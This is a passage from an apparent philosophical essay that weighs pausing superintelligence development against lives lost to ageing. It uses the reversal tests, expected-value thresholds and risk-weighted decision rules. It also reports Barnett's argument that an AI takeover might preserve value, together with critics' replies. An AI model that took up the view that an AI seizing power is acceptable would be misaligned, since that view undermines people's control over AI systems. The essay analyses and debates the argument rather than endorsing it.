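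He thinks it made sense for earlier generations to seek peace of mind by accepting death, because they could do nothing about ageing. But once a remedy becomes possible, he thinks stories that counsel acceptance become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". Nebel's point about giving up unrealistic ambitions applies here. A short child may be happier if he stops wanting to be the world's best basketball player, but that doesn't show the life he settles for is better than the one he wanted. Likewise, a dying man may be happier for having accepted his death, but living on in good health could still be better for him.

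The fable is much less helpful about risk, because the missile never threatens the whole kingdom. One test goes astray and kills several hundred people in a hospital. If the final shot missed, the scientists would need about four years to build another missile. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that everything is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but the king sends her back to check everything again.

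The king's decision is numerically defensible. The dragon would kill about 146 million people in four more years, so a week's wait, during which 700,000 people die, is justified if it lowers the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. He also refuses to stop the last train, with a thousand people on board, in case stopping it disturbs the dragon. This sympathetic portrayal of delay is surprising in a story about the urgency of saving lives.

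If a miss had been certain to kill a billion people, the week's delay would have been justified even if it lowered the chance of a miss by only 0.07 percentage points. The people in the fable also hear the proposal at a public meeting, back it and raise money for it. Bostrom wrote the fable to argue for research into ageing. His argument would support any safe cure, whether or not it came from AI, but it gives no reason to prefer a route to the cure that might kill everyone.

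### The reversal test

People might accept the present length of life only because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias. Their main example is a medically safe and affordable treatment that raises everybody's intelligence. Critics worry that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord consider only whether the consequences would be good, and leave open whether some moral rule might still forbid the treatment.

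The test starts with a critic who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall. He then considers the opposite change, a safe method of making everyone slightly less intelligent. If he thinks this would also be bad, as he probably will, he believes that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. He has to explain why that should be true, and if he can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

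The burden falls on him because intelligence could take a wide range of values and very few of them are local optima. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity had stopped at one. Coincidences sometimes have explanations, though, and Bostrom and Ord consider four.

Evolution might have produced the best level of a trait. This is plausible for the size of the human heart relative to the body, since people with badly proportioned hearts would have died young. It is less plausible for intelligence. Large brains once required a lot of food and made birth dangerous, but both problems are now much smaller. Evolution may also never have produced the right combination of genes, and it favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make people happy.

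Transition costs are another possible explanation. The metric system may be better than American measurements, but switching might not be worth the expense. Similarly, if children became cleverer, schools would have to rewrite their lessons. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear these costs once and enjoy the benefits permanently.

A critic may also appeal to risk, suspecting that the possible losses are large and the possible gains small. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertain outcomes can turn out better than expected. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature or modern medicine. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and greater intelligence might also help people survive other dangers, such as pandemics.

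Finally, a critic who holds a person-affecting view may see no reason to create cleverer people, since those people would not otherwise have existed. But living people could take the treatment themselves, or benefit from the discoveries of a cleverer younger generation. Almost everyone would think it foolish to eat lead paint and become stupider, so anyone who thinks that becoming a little cleverer would do them no good needs a reason.

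The test does not favour every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might be pointless, because clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people's current height and being taller would bring no obvious benefit.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to the length of life. In *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about the effects of much longer lives and wondered whether people already live too long. But it said it would not want to undo the past century's thirty-year increase in American life expectancy. Bostrom and Ord say that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needs to give an argument for the present one.

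The daily toll fails the test in the same way. Hardly anyone would welcome a rise from the current 170,000 deaths a day to 180,000. Someone who also sees no improvement in a fall to 160,000 must explain what is special about the current number, and it is hard to think of a good explanation. We should prevent these deaths if we can do so safely. But Bostrom and Ord assume that their treatment is medically safe, while people dispute whether superintelligence would be safe.

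### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh, and a biased person may weigh them badly, so Bostrom and Ord added a second test. In it, a chemical has contaminated the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a gene therapy that will permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy.

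Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster, because the therapy still works and the poison no longer cancels it. Bostrom and Ord consider it absurd for people to poison the water themselves to stay as they are. Leaving the water clean would have the same consequences as giving the therapy to people who had never been poisoned, so if leaving it clean is good, there is a strong case that giving them the therapy is good too.

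This test separates two meanings of "status quo". The therapy preserves the current level of intelligence, while leaving the water clean preserves the default, which is whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Someone who prefers the status quo has to decide which of the two to preserve.

Bostrom and Ord claim that the answers already account for transition costs and risk, since anyone who worried about them could say so when the chemical disappeared. This is not entirely convincing, because by then people would have lived with the therapy for many years and learned whether it had side effects, which someone who refuses it today cannot know from experience. The difference in knowledge would be much greater with superintelligence, because a society that had lived with one for years would know that it had not killed everybody.

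### Testing the speed of AI development

Governments and companies could make AI development faster or slower, so we can apply the reversal test to its speed. Suppose a woman thinks delaying superintelligence by a year would be bad because people would die waiting for cures. By the same reasoning, bringing it forward by a year should be good, since more people would live to receive the cures. If she thinks this would be bad too, because researchers would have less time to make it safe, she has to explain why the present speed is best.

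Suppose that a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand and a year's acceleration would raise it by the same amount. Someone who rejects both needs a further reason, because rejecting the delay implies that getting the medicine a year earlier is worth that much risk, and rejecting the acceleration implies that it is not.

The speed of AI development depends on how much money investors will provide, how many chips factories can make and what rival companies are doing. Nothing like evolution has tuned it. Market competition can't be relied on to find an efficient speed either, because a company that caused a global catastrophe would bear only a tiny part of the harm and so has too little reason to slow down.

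Changing the speed of AI development would cost money in either direction. A pause would require new laws and inspectors, and would leave expensive data centres idle. A crash programme to speed up development would require power stations and trained staff. These costs could justify keeping the current speed if a change would make little difference, but they are small compared with millions of lives.

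Risk is usually a reason to go slower or faster rather than to keep the present speed. It is a reason to slow down if more time makes AI safer, but no reason to wait if more time doesn't help. The present speed could be the safest only if both changes were dangerous, for instance because slowing down would let a careless rival overtake and speeding up would make the leading company skip its safety work. Both could well be dangerous to some extent, but it would be surprising if the two dangers balanced exactly at today's speed. Person-affecting reasons don't specifically support today's speed either. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and a fair compromise between them could be faster or slower than the present rate.

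The main participants pass this test easily. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI development should stop, and Andreessen opposes any slowdown, so neither side claims that the present speed is ideal. The test is harder to pass for an official who rejects both a moratorium and a crash programme but can't say why.

A double reversal test for the pace of AI could start with an earthquake that destroys several chip factories and sets AI back by a year. Should governments pay for emergency factories to restore the old pace? If they do, and the damaged factories later reopen, development will soon be faster than it was before the earthquake. Should governments then close the emergency factories? Anyone who would build them and then keep them has good reason to support building extra factories today.

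We can also run the test in the other direction. Suppose a lucky discovery makes AI much cheaper to develop, and governments tax computing to hold development to its old pace. Years later the benefits of the discovery run out, and keeping the tax would make development slower than it was before the discovery. Anyone who would introduce the tax and then keep it has good reason to support such a tax now.

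Nearly everyone gives the answers Bostrom and Ord expect about intelligence, because nobody wants brain damage, but people's answers about AI depend on how dangerous they think it is. Someone who fears superintelligence would welcome the delay the earthquake caused and see no reason to build emergency factories in the first place.

Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to include an optimum. Building superintelligence at all is an enormous change, unlike the small change of moving its arrival by a year, and someone who opposes building it is not claiming that the world is at the best point on some scale.

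### Objections to the tests

The philosopher Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modification, that they overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. He also doubts the lesson of the *Australopithecus* debate. He thinks the tribe would probably have lived longer with human intelligence, but sees no good reason to think it would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial groups seem at least as happy as people in industrial societies. He still counts the longer lives as a clear point in favour of enhancement, and many supporters of superintelligence hope for the same benefit.

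In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann compared the way Bostrom and Ord reverse the burden of proof to the tactics of creationists, who claim equal standing for their theory because biologists can't absolutely prove evolution. Clarke replies that creationists are evading overwhelming evidence, and that no comparable evidence shows that people are right to oppose enhancement. This reply also works for AI, where neither side has evidence as strong as that for evolution. Nordmann also complained that Bostrom and Ord neglect approaches to ethics that focus on neither consequences nor duties. Someone might think, for instance, that rushing to build superintelligence is arrogant whatever the outcome, and the tests do not address that objection.

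Christian Weidemann criticised the double reversal test in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), a paper about who bears the burden of proof in applied ethics. The test has had little influence. Clarke, who calls it rather complicated, could find no philosopher who had applied it in print.

The short essay *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends status quo bias on the grounds that inherited inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. This may be partly right, since an animal that eats every unfamiliar berry is likely to be poisoned. But Bostrom and Ord's remarks about evolution apply here too. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive and now makes people ill, and we can't use a general wariness of new things to work out which ones are dangerous.

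### Conserving what is valuable

One defence of the status quo is that existing things can deserve a loyalty that their replacements do not. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A curator with this bias would not burn an old painting to make room for a slightly better one.

Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. The new children do not make up for the loss of the old ones. Nebel thinks that if Cohen is right, status quo bias is sometimes rational, which offers a way to answer the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence could give the reason that either change would damage existing ways of life, although the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh that damage.

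This does not mean that everything familiar deserves protection. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now.

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, makes the obvious objection that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. This objection is strong against someone who wants to keep left-hand traffic for its own sake, but weak against Job. Nebel agrees that the principle supports the bias, but denies that this makes the preference for the status quo irrational. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid this dispute by proposing that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it.

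This kind of conservatism supports both sides of the AI dispute. A living person is valuable and irreplaceable, if anything is. The people born each year do not make up for those who die, any more than Job's later children replaced his first ones. A conservative therefore can't dismiss the daily deaths because the species survives. As Nebel observes, keeping the status quo sometimes means destroying something valuable.

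But a conservative also has a strong reason not to gamble with everyone's lives, and would object to machines replacing humanity even if the machines led better lives. He might also dislike a safe superintelligence if it eliminated old professions and customs. That last worry is weaker, because a cure for ageing would preserve whole human beings. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) concludes that Cohen's view provides no sweeping objection to enhancement and may even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features.

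### Choices that nobody can undo

A government can end a pause on AI, but extinction would be permanent. Similarly, a couple who put off demolishing their old house can still demolish it next year, but they can't undo the demolition if they regret it. Waiting may also be valuable because it lets people learn more before they choose.

Caution about irreversible mistakes is not status quo bias. To test for this bias, Nebel suggests asking whether someone would keep her preference if she learned that the option she favours was not the status quo. If a superintelligence were going to launch automatically tomorrow unless somebody pressed a button, a woman who worries about irreversible mistakes would press it, even though the launch would be the default.

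However, death is also irreversible, so a man who dies in the third year of a five-year pause gains nothing when it ends. A pause may also last longer than its supporters intended, and a world without superintelligence could suffer another permanent disaster, such as an engineered pandemic that better technology would have prevented. Irreversibility therefore favours a pause most clearly if the pause is short, the danger from AI is substantial and the extra time would reduce that danger.

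### Which status quo?

Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of "status quo", the present state of the world and what will happen by default, and these also differ for AI. There is no superintelligence at present, but companies will keep trying to build one if governments do nothing. An unjustified preference for the status quo would therefore lead someone to support a pause if she favors the present state, or to oppose it if she favors the default.

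Two people could agree on every fact and still accuse each other of status quo bias, because they have different ideas of what the status quo is. A retired teacher may think of it as the life she knows, in which people grow old, die and leave the world to their grandchildren, so she sees superintelligence as an intrusion that a pause would keep out. An official in a ministry of industry may think of it as growing companies, new data centres and rising tax revenue, so he sees the pause as the intrusion.

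The teacher can test whether today's death toll is an acceptable baseline by imagining that a safe superintelligence already exists and has halved the daily toll. She would hardly want to get rid of the superintelligence and bring the deaths back, which suggests that she should not treat today's toll as natural. But she can still oppose building one now, because the imagined superintelligence is safe by assumption and a real one might not be.

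The official can imagine that countries have long had an effective ban on building superintelligence and that somebody has proposed lifting it, with the same hopes for medicine and the same chance of catastrophe as today. If he would keep that ban but wouldn't introduce one now, his opinion depends on which rule happens to be in force. He might be able to justify this by the difficulty of negotiating a ban and getting other countries to obey it. If he can't, he is probably biased against a pause.

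## Weighing a continuing toll against a chance of extinction

According to Ritchie and Mathieu's figures for 2025, about 0.77% of the people alive die in a year. That percentage can be a starting point for weighing a pause against a chance of extinction.

### Counting people now alive

Suppose a superintelligence launched today would either kill everyone or prevent every death over the coming year. A one-year pause would then allow 63 million deaths. It would also save, on average, 8.2 billion lives multiplied by the amount it lowered the chance of extinction. The lives lost and saved are equal if the pause lowers that chance by 0.77 percentage points, or about one in 130.

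This threshold is slightly too high, because the people who die during the pause would also have died in a failed launch. It is far too high if the technology would have prevented only some of the deaths. Let p be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, d the share of people who die in a year, and f the fraction of those deaths that the technology would have prevented. The pause breaks even when it lowers the risk by f × d × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − d).

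Setting f at 1 is unrealistic, since superintelligence would not stop every car crash within a year. If it would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the pause results in at most 6.3 million preventable deaths, and the required cut in risk is a tenth as large.

| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Cut needed if AI would have prevented every death | Cut needed if AI would have prevented a tenth |
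|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 points (77% of the risk) | 0.08 points (8% of the risk) |
| 10% | 0.70 points (7% of the risk) | 0.07 points (0.7% of the risk) |
| 50% | 0.39 points (0.8% of the risk) | 0.04 points (0.08% of the risk) |

If AI would have prevented every death during a year's pause, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% should wait only if the year's work would remove about three-quarters of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. But even someone with the higher estimate has no reason to wait, by this calculation, if they think another year of research would achieve nothing.

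Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, considered a case much less favourable to pausing, in which AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a ten-year pause halves it. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause. That is 8.3% of the present population, which far outweighs the benefit of removing a 1% chance of catastrophe. However, Barnett assumed that without the pause, AI would have led to medicine that saved all 680 million. If it would have saved only a tenth of them, the pause would cause the deaths of 0.83% of the population, and pausing would be slightly better. One critic accepted the arithmetic for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to lower the risk by more than a percentage point a year.

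These sums all count every death as an equal loss. That is about right if the technology would give everyone the same very long life, since people who die just before it arrives and people it kills both miss that life. It is wrong if the technology would only postpone death by ten years. In that case, 63 million people would lose ten years each because of the pause, while in an extinction the average person would lose about 50, the 40 they already expected plus the extra ten. The threshold would then fall from 0.77 percentage points to about 0.15.

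### Ten million years for one percentage point

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. In his 2003 essay, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars, a loss he called astronomical waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

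Despite this apparently overwhelming reason to hurry, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If people could live among the stars for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total, which would justify a delay of up to ten million years. The size of the population doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses equally.

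By this reasoning, a year's pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. If only people now alive count, the reduction has to exceed one in 130, which is about eight million times as large.

The argument assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. The argument also assumes that we care about future people as much as present ones. If we gave people's welfare 1% less weight for each year further in the future, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the future's value. The threshold would then be about one percentage point, which is higher than the threshold when only people now alive are counted.

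Bostrom limited his conclusion to people who want as many worthwhile lives as possible. In the same essay, he acknowledged that someone who cares only about people alive now has to balance safety against speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit.

### Whether an AI takeover would end everything valuable

Barnett argued in 2025 that even people who want as many worthwhile lives as possible should not rely on the argument from astronomical waste. Unlike an asteroid that sterilised the Earth, an AI that wiped us out could still settle the stars. If its descendants were conscious and lived well, most of the value in Bostrom's calculation would survive. Utilitarians aim to maximise welfare, regardless of which species enjoys it. Barnett concluded that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

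He thought extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. He agreed that a utilitarian could still favour delay if there were evidence that the AIs would be unconscious or would cause great suffering, but he didn't think anyone had supplied much evidence of either.

Barnett's conclusion requires an AI civilisation to be almost exactly as valuable as ours, or better. If it would be nine-tenths as valuable, extinction would lose only a tenth of what Bostrom feared. To be worthwhile, a year's pause would then need to lower the risk by one in 100 million instead of one in a billion, and a utilitarian would still want to wait. Barnett replies that we don't know which civilisation would be better, and that a 51% chance that it is ours shouldn't decide policy.

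Barnett's critics gave several reasons to think the odds are more lopsided than that. Some humans are known to want to create good lives on a large scale, but we know little about what an AI that seized power would want. Killing eight billion people to get its way would also be strong evidence that the AI had bad values. Barnett replied that most people aren't utilitarians either, and that AI systems learn their moral concepts from human writing. That reply isn't very reassuring, since someone can understand moral concepts and still act against them.

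The most convincing answer is that people who stay in control can study AI minds and hand over power later if the AIs seem worthy of it. An AI that had taken over would be unlikely to hand power back. Barnett objected that delay might entrench human values that are worse than the alternative. It might, but human values have changed a great deal in the past few centuries, and they can change again only if humanity survives.

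Other critics argued that living people strongly prefer that humanity continue, whereas AIs that nobody has built don't yet want anything, and we do them no wrong by not building them. Barnett doubted that the preference was very strong, because people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. But one household's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives, so these spending habits don't show that people are indifferent to extinction.

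Counting only people now alive, Barnett thought they should prefer faster progress if they put the risk of extinction fairly low, such as below 15%. But their choice should also depend on how much a pause would reduce that risk. At a 15% risk, a year's pause would be worthwhile for them if it removed about a twentieth of that risk, even if AI would have prevented every death that year.

### Why extinction may be worse than the deaths in it

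Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, including the deaths and suffering. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths and suffering. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if no humans existed, although they may still condemn a violent end.

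In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the classic argument that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for millions of years.

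Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that extinction also matters to people who would not live to see it. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He thought many of them would lose heart in much of what they do. It would seem pointless to work on a cure for cancer that was decades away, and perhaps even to write a novel. Living people therefore have a stake in later generations, and someone who holds a person-affecting view can count that stake. It adds less to the badness of a sudden AI catastrophe, because people who die without warning have no time to lose heart.

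Johann Frick, whose vaccine example appeared earlier, thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake and that we should respond to this value by preserving it, much as we might preserve a language. On his view, extinction is a loss even though we have no duty to create happy people. He can therefore avoid counting Bostrom's trillions of lives per second as a loss, because preserving a language doesn't require as many speakers as possible. But Frick needs to explain why flourishing AIs could not carry on what is valuable in humanity, and Barnett presses this point.

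On a strict person-affecting view, human extinction involves no loss beyond the harm to people who already exist. Someone who holds this view can still regard an AI catastrophe as the worst event in history, since it would kill 8.2 billion people who wanted to live.

Her view has an awkward consequence, though. If even a trip to the supermarket may change who is conceived, a major policy certainly will. If we buried nuclear waste carelessly and it poisoned people 300 years from now, almost none of them would have existed under a more careful policy, so on a strict person-affecting view we would have done them no wrong. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to give future people some weight, but it doesn't show that we must create as many of them as possible.

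A person can think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves without using astronomical numbers. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad can divide the threshold by about ten. If the risk is 10% and every death is preventable, a year's pause would then need to lower the risk by only 0.07 percentage points.

### Choosing by the worst case

Each calculation so far has multiplied the size of a loss by its probability. Some people think this is the wrong way to treat a catastrophe, or that we don't know the probabilities well enough to do it. Their alternatives are easiest to compare when both choices have the same expected number of deaths. Suppose that launching AI today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that pausing for a year would cut this to 9.3%, and that a safe launch today would prevent every death during that year. Either choice leads to about 820 million expected deaths.

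The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is that everyone dies, whether the launch is today or next year. Maximin favours the pause only because people would live a little longer first, and next year it would favour another pause for the same reason.

Maximin provides a stronger case for a permanent ban, but only if a ban would rule out extinction. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also kill everyone, extinction is still the worst outcome under a ban. Maximin also ignores how likely each outcome is. A person who followed it strictly would never cross a road to collect a fortune, since a lorry might hit her.

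Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls, the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents could justify both preferences. Weighing current mortality against the danger from superintelligence is a similar choice, because death rates are known and the probability of catastrophe is not.

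Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a rule in which you judge each option by the credible set of probabilities that makes it look worst. If credible estimates of the danger run from 1% to 30%, and a pause would remove 7% of the risk whatever its level, you judge both options at 30%. Launching today then leads to 2.46 billion expected deaths and pausing to 2.33 billion, so pausing is better under this rule.

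But the effect of a pause is uncertain too. If it might let a careless rival take the lead and raise the danger from 30% to 31%, the worst estimate for pausing is 2.59 billion deaths, and the rule favours launching. Ambiguity aversion supports a pause only when we are more confident that waiting would help than about how dangerous AI is.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak developed a less extreme rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted utility starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of the chance as the weight. A coin toss that pays £100 or nothing has an expected value of £50, but this person multiplies £100 by a half squared and values the bet at £25.

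In the example, launching today offers a 90% chance that 8.2 billion people live through the year. Squaring the probability gives 0.81, so the launch is worth 6.64 billion lives. The pause offers a 90.7% chance that 8.14 billion people survive, which is worth 6.69 billion by the same calculation. Someone with this attitude to risk would wait if the pause lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.35 percentage points, half the reduction that expected value requires.

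The result changes if we apply the rule to each person separately. With a launch today, an average person has a 90% chance of being alive afterwards. With a pause, she has a 99.23% chance of surviving the year and then a 90.7% chance of surviving the launch, so her overall chance is also 90%. However cautious she is, she has no reason to prefer either. The rule therefore favours pausing only if it is worse for everyone to risk dying together than for each person to run the same risk separately. Parfit's argument is a reason to think it is worse. A strict contractualist, who considers one person's complaint at a time, might disagree.

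Richard Pettigrew has argued that a risk-averse utilitarian may even prefer human extinction, because they should give extra weight to any chance that the long future contains vast misery. Few people will accept his conclusion, but his argument shows that Buchak's rule needs an assumption about which outcome is worst.

### The precautionary principle

Governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle. Almost everyone can accept the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental harm. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if nobody has shown that it will.

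*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Researchers can't reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous abilities, so the paper concludes that governments should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting a catastrophic threshold. A driver in thick fog slows down for the same reason. But if he is taking a dying passenger to hospital, poor visibility alone doesn't settle how much he should slow down.

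The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option. A ban on nuclear power removes one danger, but people may burn more coal and die from the smoke. With AI, the principle forbids launching because a launch might kill everyone, and it forbids pausing because people might die of diseases that AI could have helped cure. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

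The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to repair the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). In his version, anyone who applies the principle must first specify how serious the harm has to be and how much evidence is needed, and then apply the same standards to the precaution. If there is that much evidence that the precaution would itself cause harm that serious, they can't use the principle to recommend it. Among the remaining precautions, they should prefer the one with the fewest bad side effects.

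Suppose we set the level of harm at human extinction and require only a scientifically plausible way it could happen. Launching a superintelligence meets that standard if we find the arguments of people like Yudkowsky and Soares plausible. The deaths of 63 million people, however terrible, fall short of extinction, so the principle recommends a pause. If we set the level at ten million deaths instead, the pause may also meet the standard, in which case the principle recommends neither option.

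Steel's version therefore supports pausing if extinction is treated as a separate category, but it doesn't settle the question if mass death is enough to trigger it. Even the higher standard might rule out a pause that could plausibly cause extinction itself, perhaps by giving a reckless military the lead. The preference for few side effects is a reason to choose the narrowest pause that works, such as one that lets hospitals use existing AI.

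### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting before an irreversible step can be worthwhile even for someone with no special dislike of risk. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

The option value of waiting depends on how likely we are to learn something that would change the decision. Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a year of testing might reveal whether the system is lethal. Nobody would launch a system they knew to be lethal. If AI would have prevented every death during that year, testing is worth the wait if it has more than about a 7% chance of exposing a lethal system. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a 0.7% chance is enough. Both are low thresholds for a serious research programme. How many more years to wait depends on how quickly further research stops producing new findings, which researchers try to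 capture in models of the best launch date.

A pause has no option value if nobody learns anything from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that is exposed to some danger for as long as it holds a powerful system. If the laboratory learns nothing during a pause and its computing power stays the same, waiting only prolongs the exposure.

In the model's worked example, an early pause slightly reduces the risk even if nobody learns anything during it, provided that computing power keeps growing. The laboratory resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped, so it passes through the later stages of development faster and spends less time exposed to danger at each. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the system the laboratory is holding is by then so dangerous that keeping it during the pause adds more risk than the later speed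 removes. The result assumes that moving faster is not much more dangerous in itself. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

Waiting can also become harder to sustain over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given level by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount. To remain effective, a treaty that restricted only large computing centres would then have to extend to much smaller ones, which is why the proposal also covers research. Even so, the paper warns that five years might not be enough.

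### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Bostrom's threshold of one in a billion raises a different worry, that a minute chance of affecting a large enough future outweighs any ordinary good. Philosophers call this "fanaticism". However small the chance of a benefit, a fanatical rule prefers it to the certainty of saving a million lives, provided the benefit is large enough.

A stranger could exploit someone who followed such a rule. He might claim to have magical powers and offer to create 10³⁰ happy people in exchange for her wallet. She thinks he is almost certainly lying, but even if she gives his story only a one in a billion billion chance of being true, the expected benefit is a trillion happy people. She would have to hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

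On both sides of the dispute over AI, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can decide the question. It could lead someone who counts future people to demand a century's pause for a one in a million chance of saving the species, or lead someone who counts only living people to demand an immediate launch because those people have a slight chance of living for billions of years. Bostrom noticed the second possibility in 2003, and thought that an expected-utility maximiser might find even a small chance of such a life compelling. Once chances this small decide the question, a guess that AIs would be slightly happier than human beings could reverse the recommendation.

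One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But any cut-off seems arbitrary, and many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. If a factory had a one in a million chance of killing each of its eight million neighbours, its owner might dismiss the risk to each person, though on average eight would die. Another response is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Near the limit, however, saving another billion lives would count for almost nothing.

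Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way of weighing tiny probabilities against enormous benefits has uncomfortable implications. Suppose someone can exchange a certain benefit for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely, then exchange that for a larger and slightly less likely one, and so on. Each exchange looks worth making, but a long enough series ends with almost no chance of getting anything. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the exchanges, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or accept every exchange and still deny that the final gamble is better than the first benefit.

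This is a serious objection to basing a pause on a one in a billion chance, but it is much weaker against someone who believes a year's research would lower the danger from 10% to 9%. That one percentage point reduction is larger than an average person's chance of dying in the coming year, and nobody considers it fanatical to worry about that chance.

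## Models of the best time to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how long a pause should last, rather than whether a pause of one fixed length is worthwhile. He counts only people now alive and looks for the launch date that gives them the most years of life on average. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, theology and the welfare of digital minds, and treats the launch as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone.

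### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone whose risk of death stayed at that level would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

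(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold falls to 33% if the technology adds only 20 years to the average life, but rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

The 97% figure shows only that, in the simple model, launching superintelligence at any risk below 97% raises life expectancy. When a critic took it to be the level of risk that is acceptable under the model, Bostrom replied that this could be highly misleading, because the model ignores fairness between people and the possibility that each extra year of life matters less than the last. He included the result because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply that much smaller risks would lower life expectancy.

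The figure also doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later. Suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and 20 years of research would cut this to 10%. Launching today would give the average person 140 expected years of life, while waiting would give her about 780, even after allowing for the chance that she dies before the launch.

### When to stop waiting

Before a launch, each person in Bostrom's second model has a yearly chance m₀ of dying, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the chance drops to m₁, which is 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀. Safety research lowers this risk at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

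A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

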